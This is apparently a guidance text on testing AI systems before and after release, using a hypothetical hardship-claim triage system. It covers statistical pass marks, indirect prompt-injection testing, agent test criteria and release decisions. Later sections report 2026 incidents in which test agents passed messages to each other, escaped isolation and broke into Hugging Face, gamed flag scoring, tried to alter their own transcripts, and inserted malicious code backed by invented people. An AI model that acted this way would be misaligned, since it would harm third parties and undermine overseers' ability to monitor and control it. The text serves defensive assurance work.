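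Attackers also don't divide their attempts evenly among methods, as the test did. If one method had worked in 3 of its 30 attempts and the other nine had never worked, the overall rate would be 1%. But an attacker who had found the one that worked would succeed about 10% of the time and have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

Once an attack works, other people can copy it. If 180 claimants each wrote their own hidden instruction, a 1% success rate would mean about two false marks. If all 180 copied the same text from a website, they might all fail or nearly all succeed. The average would still be about two if most such texts failed, but the agency would face a small chance of nearly 180 false marks in one week.

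Copies of the same instruction would distort this test too, as repeated runs would distort the accuracy test. If testers had run 30 instructions ten times each, the upper bound would be closer to 9.5% than to 1%. The hardship agency therefore asked for 300 different instructions and counted the five runs of each as one attempt.

An attacker learns more slowly without feedback. Claimants don't see their mark, although they may guess it from how soon a caseworker calls. But an attacker who has access to the same commercial model elsewhere could practise on it, and the Japan AI Safety Institute notes that attackers can refine their methods on a stolen copy. The agency therefore shows testers every mark immediately, to give them the advantage that a well-prepared attacker might have.

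Limiting the number of attempts also helps. ETSI requires developers who offer a model through an API to apply controls against attacks, such as rate limits. The Standardization Administration of China requires providers to set and announce rules for suspending service to people who repeatedly enter illegal or harmful content. The hardship agency can't refuse someone who needs money for food, but it can have staff review claims when many contain the same unusual text.

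### Test an agent's tools, surroundings and memory

If the hardship system became an agent that requests documents and books appointments, a successful attack could do more than change a mark. Statement AGT.6 of the addendum has four criteria for evaluating agents, all worded as requirements for agencies.

| Criterion | Possible test | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|
| AGT.6.1: unexpected inputs | Submit a form with two different claimants' names, and a document telling the agent to cancel someone's appointment | The agent guesses who the claimant is, or cancels the appointment |
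| AGT.6.2: tools | Give it 200 tasks with a known right answer, and make the booking tool time out in some of them | It picks the wrong tool, enters the wrong date or books twice |
| AGT.6.3: environment | Put misleading text in a shared folder, and give its test account too much access | It follows the text or uses access that the task doesn't need |
| AGT.6.4: memory | Correct a claimant's address, then ask for a letter a week later | It uses the old address |

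Under AGT.6.1, the Digital Transformation Agency also expects agencies to ensure that agents stay within their constraints and access controls, and to measure how often each agent completes its task. It says agencies *can* test agents in "adversarial situations", among other methods. An agency could therefore meet the criterion by testing with inputs that are odd but not hostile, but it would then have little evidence that the constraints hold when someone tries to get around them.

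The same criterion includes letting agents evaluate their own output in a second stage of reasoning. This may catch ordinary mistakes, but it is weaker protection against a hidden instruction, because the second stage may read the same document and follow the same instruction. Testers should try to defeat both stages together rather than assume the two checks are independent.

Tests of tools under AGT.6.2 should check the details the agent sends as well as its choice of tool. Small error rates add up over a long task. An agent that makes eight tool calls per task and gets each one right 99% of the time will complete only about 92% of tasks without an error. Testers also need to check the booking system itself, because an agent may report that it made an appointment when the tool failed.

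For AGT.6.3, the environment includes the data sources, infrastructure and connected systems around the agent, and the rules that limit it. Vassilev and colleagues mention AgentDojo, a test framework that measures how often data returned by a tool can hijack an agent. The hardship agency would need its own version, built around its folders and booking system, and should record how far each attack gets. If a hidden instruction causes the agent to try to open another claimant's file and access controls stop it, the agent has still failed, even though the controls worked. One wrong permission would turn the attempt into a breach.

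AGT.6.4 covers how well an agent updates its memory and how accurately and quickly it retrieves information. It doesn't mention false entries planted by an attacker. Testers should add this case, because a planted entry can affect claims that arrive long after the attack. For example, they could upload a document stating that all future claims from one address are urgent, delete the document and submit a new claim from that address a week later. If the agent marks the claim urgent without other evidence, the agency has to find and remove the stored entry as well as block the original document.

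## How much a passed adversarial test shows

The hardship system passed its second adversarial test with no successful attack in 300 attempts, which gave an upper 95% bound of 0.99% on the attack success rate. This bound holds only if every attempt reached the model, the testers recognised every success and the model behaved as it would in live use. The table shows what happens when one of these conditions fails.

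| Problem | What remains of the evidence | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | All 300 attempts | 0.99% |
| The scoring program missed one success in five | 300 attempts, imperfectly scored | 1.2% |
| The test copy silently dropped the file in 100 attempts | 200 attempts | 1.5% |
| The model recognised 210 attempts as tests and behaved more carefully | 90 attempts | 3.3% |
| The testers never thought of a method that works | No attempts with that method | None for that method |

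The agency's limit is 1%, so any of these problems would undo the pass.

### What a large competition found

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes by attacking AI agents on the platform of the security company Gray Swan AI. The agents ran on 22 leading models in 44 simulated settings, and each had rules that the attackers tried to make it break. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that about 1.8 million attempts produced more than 62,000 violations. Attackers repeatedly beat every model, and they did much better with indirect prompt injection than with direct attacks:

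| Attacker's goal | Sessions that succeeded, direct | Sessions that succeeded, indirect |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Make the agent adopt a harmful objective | 7.0% | No figure |
| Obtain prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Make the agent take a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

Claimants can attack the hardship system only indirectly. The competition's rates don't predict that system's rate, because the models tested are now old, the agents had tools, and participants saw at once whether an attack had worked. The comparison between models is more useful to a buyer because it showed that resistance to attack had little to do with a model's size or general ability. A supplier's high benchmark scores are therefore poor evidence that its model will ignore hidden instructions.

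The organisers then selected 4,700 of the strongest attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt got the model to break the rules in 20% to 60% of the situations tested, depending on the model. With ten attempts, the figure approached 100% for most models. These attacks had already worked at least once, so the result applies to an attacker who copies proven methods. Researchers also found in 2025 that defences which pass a fixed set of tests often fail against attackers who adapt their methods to the defence.

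### Too little time, skill or access

Testers differ greatly in skill. In September 2025 the security companies HackerOne and Hack The Box ran a ten-day contest with 11 challenges and 217 active players. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that about 98% of them solved the introductory challenge but only about 34% solved the last, which had several layers of defence.

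If an agency had hired two of those players at random to test a system as hard as the last challenge, and they had worked separately, there would be a 44% chance (0.66²) that neither would break it. With five players, the chance would fall to 13%. A clean report would look the same in both cases, so it needs to include the number of testers and their experience.

The attacker's ability matters in the same way when the attacker is an AI model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy and had three OpenAI models attack it. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every run they completed. A test with GPT-5.6 Sol alone would have made the network look secure. A test report should therefore name the attacking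 model as well as the system under attack, and its result will become less reliable as attackers get better models.

Even the specialists at UK AISI often have only a short window with a new model before release, a speaker from the institute explained in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. Testers' practice can also affect the results. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 competition late, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated its attack success rate, probably because participants had already refined their methods on other models.

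The hardship agency can judge whether three weeks were enough by looking at when its testers found each of their ten methods. If they found six in the first week, three in the second and one in the third, the search was slowing down. If they instead found two, three and five, they were still improving when the time ran out. Some of that rise could come from the extra information they received in the second week, but the agency should still extend the search before it relies on the final 300 attempts.

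### A tested set-up that differs from the live one

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which began in February 2025, tried to bring tests closer to live use. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the country's media and technology regulator, matched 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The ground rules in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* required each application to be live or on its way to release, and required an outside firm to test the whole application rather than only the model. The pilot became a continuing programme in July 2025.

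Testing the whole application does not help if someone configures the test wrongly, as happened with Zero Energy. AISI designed this network with strong security controls and no deliberate way in, to see whether a model could find its own route. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error had given the model a head start.

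Twelve successes in 12 runs give a lower 95% confidence bound of 78% on the success rate (0.05^(1/12)). The bound applies to the task AISI ran, which was easier than the one it had designed because an error gave the model a head start. More successes with the same error would raise the bound without showing whether the model could succeed without the head start. AISI would have to correct the error and repeat the test to find out.

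The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is more robust. If that model had the same head start and still failed every time, the newer models are clearly better at this kind of attack. The result also shows they can find routes nobody planted, at least when they start from where the error left them.

The attackers also benefited because AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards and no security team was watching the network. The finding therefore shows what the models can do in a test, but it is much weaker evidence of what a member of the public could do to a real company with the released product.

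A fault unrelated to the model can still change the lower bound. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Excluding that run gives a lower bound of 76%, while counting it as a failure gives 66%. Excluding it is reasonable if the fault had nothing to do with the model, but the report has to mention the run so that readers can choose which figure to use.

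Setup errors in a test of an organisation's own defences can be more dangerous, because they may make a weak system look safe. The hardship agency can check for such errors with attacks it knows should work. Before the second round, testers could run the nine successful attacks from the first round against the old version of the system in the new test environment. If only four still worked, something in the environment would be blocking attacks, and a clean result on the repaired version would be little evidence that the repairs had worked.

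### Graders who disagree

The hardship test is easy to score because a mark either changes or stays the same, but most tests of agents need more judgement. In the 2025 competition, an AI system made the first decision on each attack, and human experts from AISI reviewed appeals. Participants had a reason to appeal rejections but little reason to report attacks that the system had wrongly accepted. The organisers applied a stricter AI judge before adding attacks to their benchmark.

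The choice of denominator can matter more than the judge. Dividing the competition's 62,000 successes by its 1.8 million attempts gives 3.4%. The organisers' main measure counts sessions instead, in which a participant could try many times, and gives 12.7%. A supplier could truthfully quote the lower figure, so a buyer comparing two products needs to check that both rates count the same thing.

Evaluators can also reach opposite conclusions about one model because they test different situations. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In September 2026, AISI reported that in its simulations GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, meaning attacks through software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. Both findings could be right, because a model may behave better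 on average but worse in one kind of situation. A buyer whose system would put the model in that kind of situation should give more weight to AISI's result.

People can settle some of these disagreements by reading the transcripts. Singapore's Economic Development Board reports that the country's regulator and the AI Verify Foundation concluded from their pilot that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing tests to interpreting the results. For the agent version of the hardship system, two people could independently score 50 randomly chosen transcripts that the software has marked as failed attacks. If they found five successful attacks, the agency would have to rescore the whole test.

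### When the model recognises a test

A model may behave differently if its input looks like a test. In their bias study, Vohra and Ravikiran found that models usually detected obvious tests. A model could therefore resist attacks during adversarial testing but give way to them in live use.

A model may also behave worse when it takes a situation for a harmless exercise, doing things that it would refuse to do to real people. In July 2026, agents that AISI was testing took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute cannot yet be certain when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they took them for part of a fictional scenario. Without knowing this, nobody can estimate how often the same model would take such action in ordinary work.

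More attempts won't solve this problem if they all look artificial. The hardship agency can test for it by copying 200 ordinary claims and adding "TEST" to the reference number of each copy. If the marks differ more between the originals and their copies than between two runs of the same claim, the model is reacting to signs of a test. Testers should then hide their instructions in realistic claims, with the same layout, length and spelling mistakes as genuine ones. The comparison can only reveal a reaction to the word "TEST", so the model could still react to other signs.

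### How agents under test broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks that each require an agent to exploit a given software flaw to retrieve a code called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in isolated virtual computers and had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release was responsible for most of what followed.

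OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI published its own account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a technical report, which together give this sequence:

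| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; the staff on call advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | The agents' activity disables an internal service; OpenAI makes repairs and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board and regain access to the internet |
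| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents with the intrusion |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents.

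Faulty test design contributed to the attack. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Some tasks had no valid solution, so an agent could score on them only by cheating, and OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up.

The agents also reasoned at length about how OpenAI would score them. According to METR, they worked out within hours how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. METR says they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, while OpenAI gives more weight to their search for solutions online. Both agree that OpenAI's version of the scoring program never checked how the flags were obtained, so the attack did nothing to improve the scores.

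The agents tried to alter the transcripts of their own actions, and METR found small successful alterations in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors see. An organisation that tests capable agents should therefore keep a second log where the agents cannot reach it, and compare it with the first.

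METR's investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. They relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but METR states that, apart from redactions that the report points out, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models.

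### Harm can begin before deployment

Lifecycle standards concentrate their controls on release. The Australian standard requires a readiness check before deployment and monitoring after it. At Hugging Face, the harm came from a model that nobody planned to deploy, during a test meant to make later models safer. The agents' first known message to one another was sent on 12 May, during training. A team that started monitoring only at deployment would have missed both the message and the harm.

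The live safeguards might have prevented the break-in. OpenAI later measured how readily its models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tests, and found that the tendency can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and surrounding software of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI also concluded that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning, which it had not run on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

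Testers have a good reason to remove safeguards, because they want to know what a model could do if someone got around them. But removing them also makes the test more dangerous than ordinary use. In its own incident, AISI had similarly allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters, and some of its prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to support the change. A human maintainer rejected the change, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

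Of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, 17 involved Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two came from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 acted outside the rules in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. The runs were not independent, because later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind. CyberScoop reports that the security firm Irregular also told OpenAI about models exceeding the limits of a test, and according to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies.

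The present hardship system poses little danger of this kind, because it can only return a mark. An agent that sends messages and books appointments could cause harm during a test, for example by contacting a real claimant. The agency would need several precautions beyond an isolated copy of its system:

- **Solvable tasks.** A person completes each task by the intended route first. If some tasks are impossible on purpose, the agent receives credit for stopping and reporting the problem.
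- **No internet by default.** Someone has to justify each outside connection in writing. AISI adopted this rule after its incident.
- **Monitoring during the test.** AISI's general security system noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, but the behaviour had begun on 25 July. The institute is now adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.
- **A presumption in favour of stopping.** OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, a serious alert like the one on 27 June would probably have stopped the test.

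These precautions take time and can make a test less realistic. An agent without internet access may fail a task that a real attacker would complete, so the result may understate what the model can do. This is acceptable for most public agencies, because they need to know whether their own system is safe and don't need to measure a model's maximum ability to attack others.

### The legal aftermath

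California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's timeline could become important evidence because the company has acknowledged that it should have responded faster to some early signals.

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests.

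The dispute is over Article 2 of the Act, which excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. The internal model fits that description well. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that Europe's incident-reporting rules may not cover the model that did most of the work.

There are two main arguments against applying the exclusion. First, GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, and the exclusion is harder to apply to it if it was already on the European market. Second, the exclusion in Article 2 does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the attack involved Hugging Face's real servers. But the Act defines such testing as the trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which fits an accidental escape poorly. Even if the exclusion applies, other laws,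 such as those on computer misuse, still cover the test.

A bill in the US Congress has a similar gap. Two representatives cited the Hugging Face incident as an example of the danger when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. But *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill would require developers to report a loss of control only if it happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". If the same incident happened again, the developer would have no duty under the bill to report it. The draft dates from 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

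An exemption for testing is useful because developers would have a reason to test less, or to look less closely, if every failure in a test brought a penalty. A rule could protect them when the harm stays inside the test environment and require a report when it reaches someone else. METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated more deeply, ideally by independent researchers.

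### What repeated testing has improved

Adversarial tests have also led to measurable fixes. OpenAI used automated red teaming to look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's restrictions, and trained its next model to resist them. OpenAI reports that on its own cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the requests and GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5%. The share that got through fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

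A persistent attacker would still have a good chance of succeeding. If attempts were independent, ten requests with an 8.5% chance each would produce at least one success 59% of the time. OpenAI also chose the tests itself, and a model can do well on known jailbreaks without resisting new ones. To reduce this risk, OpenAI repeated its old attacks and ran new rounds with its latest automated attackers. Account monitoring adds a defence that the refusal rate does not measure.

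The 2025 contest independently supports using several defences together. Players who had little trouble with a single filter did much worse against layered ones. They also succeeded less often at extracting data (about 75%) than at manipulating the model's output (about 83%). The challenges differed in other ways too, so the contest can't show how much of the difference came from the layers.

Even the Hugging Face incident led to fixes. OpenAI reported the flaws its agents had found to the maker of the affected software, which helps other companies that use it. It also began training its models to stop safely when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. Ordinary accuracy tests would probably not have exposed either weakness in the models, because both appeared only when many persistent agents faced tasks they could not solve.

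## Deciding on release and testing again after changes

Test results alone rarely settle a release decision. The hardship system's best estimates met all four pass marks, but for two of them the true rate could still be over the limit. Someone has to decide whether that is good enough, and others need to be able to check the reasoning.

### Build an assurance case

An assurance case sets out a claim about a system, the argument for it, the evidence and the known doubts. Engineers have long written similar documents, usually called safety cases, for railways and nuclear plants. None of the Australian criteria explicitly calls for an assurance case, but an agency needs the same material for the readiness check in Criterion 118.

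The claim has to be about a specific version and use. The hardship agency changed its instructions and text-extraction software to stop hidden instructions, so the release candidate uses version 16 of the instructions and version 3.0 of the extraction software. The agency claims that with this version, fewer people in urgent need will wait in the ordinary queue, no language group will get a much worse service, and outsiders will rarely be able to change a mark.

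The argument is that the four pass marks cover these points, as long as caseworkers still read every claim. In the table, "demonstrated" means the whole 95% interval (for attacks, the upper bound) is within the limit.

| Target | Evidence | Status | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss at most 5% of urgent claims | 24 of 600 (4.0%) | Met only by the estimate | The true rate could be 5.9% |
| Wrongly mark at most 10% of other claims | 8.7% | Demonstrated | Staff may ignore marks that are often wrong |
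| Gap between language groups of at most 3 points | 4.6 points before a repair, 1.5 in the formal test | Failed, repaired, now met only by the estimate | The true gap could be 5.7 points |
| At most 1% of hidden instructions succeed | 9 of 300, then 0 of 300 after a repair | Failed, repaired, demonstrated | Testers tried only ten methods |

The accuracy figures are also in some doubt because the agency used its 6,000 test claims to reject one repair and accept another. Those claims are therefore no longer a fully independent test, and the 4.0% may make the version that would go live look slightly more accurate than it is.

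The system is very probably better than the present method, but the agency hasn't shown that it is as good as planned.

### Refuse, delay, restrict or release in full

| Decision | What would justify it | The hardship system |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system is worse than the present method, or could cause a serious harm that nobody can prevent or correct | Not justified, because it misses about half as many urgent claims as staff |
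| Delay | A repair or further test would probably settle the doubt, and waiting would harm few people | Hard to justify |
| Restricted release | The benefit is likely, and limits or human checks can contain the remaining doubt | Justified if staff keep sorting by hand for now |
| Full release | The agency has demonstrated every pass mark on the version going live | Not yet justified |

Delaying release would also harm people. Labelling 18,250 more claims would take four full-time caseworkers about five months, and the agency would still have only about an even chance of showing that the system meets the miss-rate target. If the estimates are right, about 67 more people in urgent need would wait during those five months than if the system were in use.

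A restricted release could start sooner if staff kept sorting claims by hand and a claim went to the front of the queue whenever either they or the model marked it urgent. Only 15 of the 600 urgent claims in the formal test were missed by both staff and the model, so the miss rate would be 2.5%, with a 95% interval of 1.5% to 4.1%. That would be enough to show that this arrangement meets the 5% target, provided the repaired version misses much the same claims as the tested one.

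The drawback is that false alarms from both staff and the model would reach the queue. If staff wrongly mark 3,000 claims a year and the model about 3,100, the total could be as high as 6,100, or 17% of non-urgent claims. The official in charge would have to approve a temporary exception to the 10% limit and find up to 260 extra hours of staff time over six months.

Those six months would also produce new evidence, because caseworkers eventually read every claim and can record whether it was urgent when it arrived. By the end, the agency would have about 2,000 urgent claims, just enough to show that the model meets the 5% target if the observed miss rate stayed at 4.0%. Seeing the model's mark may influence a caseworker's judgment, so a colleague who has not seen it should label a sample of the claims.

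Six months would not be long enough to draw a conclusion about the language gap, because only about 400 of those claims would be in languages other than English. The agency could therefore stop sorting English claims by hand but continue doing so for the others until it has enough evidence.

The Australian government's chatbot for public servants, GovAI Chat, had a similarly restricted release. The Department of Finance began an eight-week trial for up to 5,000 people on 28 April 2026. Users could enter only public or low-sensitivity information, and a wider trial depended on a decision about readiness.

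### Go through the release steps

Statements 31 to 36 of the Australian standard cover integration and deployment. Only three of their 14 criteria are required.

| Step | Criteria | What the hardship agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Security authorisation | 110 (recommended) | Gets formal approval to run the system, including the supplier's part |
| Continuity plan | 113 (required) | Plans and rehearses a day of sorting entirely by hand |
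| Staging environment | 114–116 (recommended) | Runs the release version in a copy of the live environment and measures it against the pass marks |
| Readiness check | 118 (required) | Confirms that the code, model and data match the versions under test |
| Phased rollout | 117 (required) | Starts with a small share of claims |
| Rollback | 120–123 (recommended) | Prepares and tests a way back |

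The readiness check should cover leftovers from testing as well as version numbers. The hardship agency has to remove the testers' invented people from the model's instructions and turn back on any alarms that were off during the tests. The Digital Transformation Agency also advises agencies to understand whether a model updates itself in live use and whether they can disable this. If the supplier can change the model overnight, the version in use the next day may not be the one the agency approved.

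In the first phase of the rollout, the agency could send 5% of claims through the system, or about eight a day. After four weeks it would have marks for 160 claims, about 16 of them urgent. That is enough to reveal a broken connection but too few to estimate accuracy well. A system with a true miss rate of 4% has a 48% chance of missing at least one of 16 urgent claims, so a single miss would not be a reason to stop.

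A better rule would be to stop at three misses. The agency would then wrongly stop a system with a 4% miss rate about 2% of the time. If the miss rate had risen to 20%, the agency would catch it about 65% of the time. Two caseworkers would need only 27 hours to label all 160 claims, so the agency can check every one.

A phased rollout is much less useful if the agency cannot undo it. For a new system, the "last stable version" is the old way of working. The hardship agency can return to hand sorting only while it still has enough staff who know how to do it. Later it may want to return to an earlier model, so the contract has to require the supplier to keep offering it.

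Rollback must also cover the claims already in the queue. If staff discover a fault after three days of full use, they will have to reread about 480 claims, which would take 40 hours. The agency should rehearse and time this before release.

### Name the person who accepts the remaining risk

ETSI warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems despite the controls. Someone with authority over the service has to accept or refuse that residual risk. The note to Criterion 118 mentions approvals, but nothing in Statements 31 to 36 requires a named person to accept the risk.

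The Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) describes two separate approvals at the Australian Taxation Office. The head of the data science team decides whether a model is technically ready, and a manager from the business area decides whether to accept it. This division makes sense for the hardship agency too. A technical lead can confirm that the miss rate might be 5.9%, but the person responsible for hardship payments should decide whether that risk to claimants is acceptable.

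The acceptance should include the numbers. For the restricted release, the official would accept that the model might miss 5.9% of urgent claims, that the gap between language groups might reach 5.7 points, and that testers tried only ten ways of hiding instructions. The official would also record the temporary false-alarm limit, the hand sorting that makes the risk tolerable, and an end date. If hand sorting stops before that date, the acceptance no longer applies.

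### Test again after changes

Criterion 128 requires periodic testing after deployment, even if nobody has changed the system. Changes and incidents call for additional tests:

| Trigger | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier updates the model | Accuracy, language gap and hidden instructions |
| The agency changes the instructions or eligibility guidance | Accuracy and language gap; hidden instructions if the wording on uploaded text changes |
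| Claims arrive in a new format or language | Accuracy on fresh claims of that kind, and attacks that use the new format |
| The system gets a new tool or permission | The threat model, access controls and attacks through that tool |
| The claims or the marks drift | Accuracy on a fresh sample of recent claims |
| An incident occurs | The failed case, similar cases and any control that should have stopped it |

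ETSI recommends, but does not require, that developers treat a major update as a new version of the model and repeat security testing and evaluation. However, it separately requires evaluations to be rerun on released models, so an operator that adopts an updated model would still find it hard to justify relying on its old results.

The Standardization Administration of China requires providers to have a process for repeating their in-house safety assessment after important updates and upgrades. Neither standard defines "major" or "important". The hardship agency should write its own definition before the first update, while nobody is under pressure to call a change minor.

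The main argument against repeating everything is the staff time it would take. If the supplier updated its model four times a year, labelling new claims and repeating the adversarial test after each update would take 4,900 hours a year, roughly the annual work of three people. The agency might then delay useful security updates or give up testing altogether.

Back-to-back testing can reduce this work. The agency runs the old and new versions on 10,000 recent claims that nobody has labelled. If the marks differ on 200 of them, caseworkers need to label only those 200, which takes about 33 hours. On the other 9,800, both versions are right or both are wrong, so labelling them would not help determine which version is better.

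Suppose 30 of the 200 claims turn out to be urgent, and the old version caught 18 of them while the new one caught 12. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 36% of the time. The agency could run more claims or look for a pattern in the 18 that the new version missed. This method doesn't measure either version's miss rate, so the agency still needs a full test from time to time. It also needs a new round of attacks, because ordinary claims contain few or no hidden instructions.

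Monitoring has to detect unannounced changes, which is slow when errors are rare. About 33,000 claims a year will be unmarked, and at a 4% miss rate only 160 of them will be urgent. If staff check 20 random unmarked claims a day, they will find about two misses a month, or about four if the miss rate doubles. An alert set at five misses in a month would take nearly three months on average to detect the doubling.

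The agency can speed this up by also checking claims that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are more likely. It should keep the random sample as well, because a model can also give a very low score to a claim that qualifies for faster treatment. Complaints from claimants can also reveal misses, but people who do not know they were entitled to faster treatment are unlikely to complain.

For agents, the Digital Transformation Agency extends monitoring to changes in constraints and authorisations. If another team gives an agent's account access to a payment system, the agent can become more dangerous even though its software and version number are unchanged. Such a change should trigger a new test.

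Every incident should add at least one case to the regression tests. Before the agency shuts down the old system, it can test the replacement by running both on the same claims. Criterion 145 requires the agency to keep compliance records after the shutdown, and these should include the failures that the next team will need to test for.

### Who checks the checkers

Internal reviewers know the service and can see everything, but they may depend on the manager who wants the release. Independent testers are freer to report bad news, although the agency chooses them and sets their scope. If the contract covers only the model, even an excellent tester will not find a fault in the extraction software.

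Organisations also have to review the outside reports they receive and act on them. ANAO's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities* covers 27 large Australian government bodies in 2025–26. Three of its four findings on IT governance concerned how the bodies assured themselves about outside IT services. Some had received assurance reports but had not reviewed them properly or acted on the risks.

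Since 2026, Australian agencies have also had an AI Review Committee, drawn from across the public service. Lucy Poole (2026), a deputy chief executive at the Digital Transformation Agency, said in a July speech that the committee advises on the most sensitive or high-risk uses before they go live. Its advice is not binding, and the agency seeking it remains accountable. Poole urged agencies to seek advice early enough for it to shape the design.

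An assessor could also use TS 104 216, ETSI's companion text on conformance. Wired-Gov, a British site that carries government news, described it in January 2026 as still in development, so a buyer should check its status before asking a supplier for an assessment. Only one of the hardship system's four pass marks concerns security, so even after a good assessment, the release decision would still depend on the other three.

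ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), numbered TS 104 008, describes automated, ongoing assessment for systems that keep changing. In its announcement, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for such systems. In the hardship system, automation would work well for checking version numbers and response times. To measure missed claims, people would still need to decide which claims were urgent.

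In China, the compulsory filing lets the authorities question the provider's safety assessment. Under the standard's reference methods, an item is compliant only if the assessor obtains every expected result. For instance, an item fails if one sampled purchase of training data has no contract. This makes it harder for a provider to explain away a gap, but many of the checks rely on records the provider wrote.

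### What an outside reviewer should ask for

A reviewer of the hardship system could learn most of what matters from these records:

- the pass marks, with dates and every later change
- the versions under test and the version now in live use
- results from every run, including failed and abandoned ones
- the list of attacks that testers did not attempt
- each fault, its repair and the result of the retest
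- the signed acceptance of residual risk, with its conditions and end date
- the log of a rollback rehearsal
- the tests the agency repeated after the last supplier update.

The reviewer should also trace a few claims through the system, because neat records can describe a process that nobody follows. For example, the Australian Taxation Office supplied 33 design documents for 14 AI models to an ANAO audit published in February 2025. Staff had ticked every document as "reviewed and accepted" before deployment, but the auditors found no evidence of approval for 15 of them. The office replied that it finalises these documents on delivery and may record updates elsewhere.

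A small sample would very likely have exposed the problem. A reviewer who picked five of the 33 documents at random would have had a 96% chance of finding at least one without approval.

Reviewers can also compare the dates of checks and deployment. The Taxation Office completed a properly approved privacy check for its models of work-related expenses about 11 months after it deployed the first of them. Reviewers should also be suspicious when pass marks appear only after the results, when the same person made and approved a change, or when a risk register lists no remaining doubts. If a system passed every test the first time, it may be very good, or the tests may have been too easy.

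### Do agencies follow the standards?

As of late November 2026, no title on the ANAO's list of current and planned audits mentioned the July 2025 technical standard. The list included a recently published report on AI and Medicare benefits, a report in preparation on Centrelink's automated decision-making, and a possible audit of agencies' readiness for AI. Because the standard is voluntary, an auditor would first have to find out which agencies had adopted it.

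In its public statement on AI, included in a collection by the ANU School of Cybernetics, the Department of Finance says the standard is among the tools it applies. The statement gives no test results.

Of 56 public bodies using AI in 2023–24, 36 had policies to govern it and only 15 had policies for assurance, according to ANAO figures cited in *AI governance in government*, an article by the law firm Mallesons.

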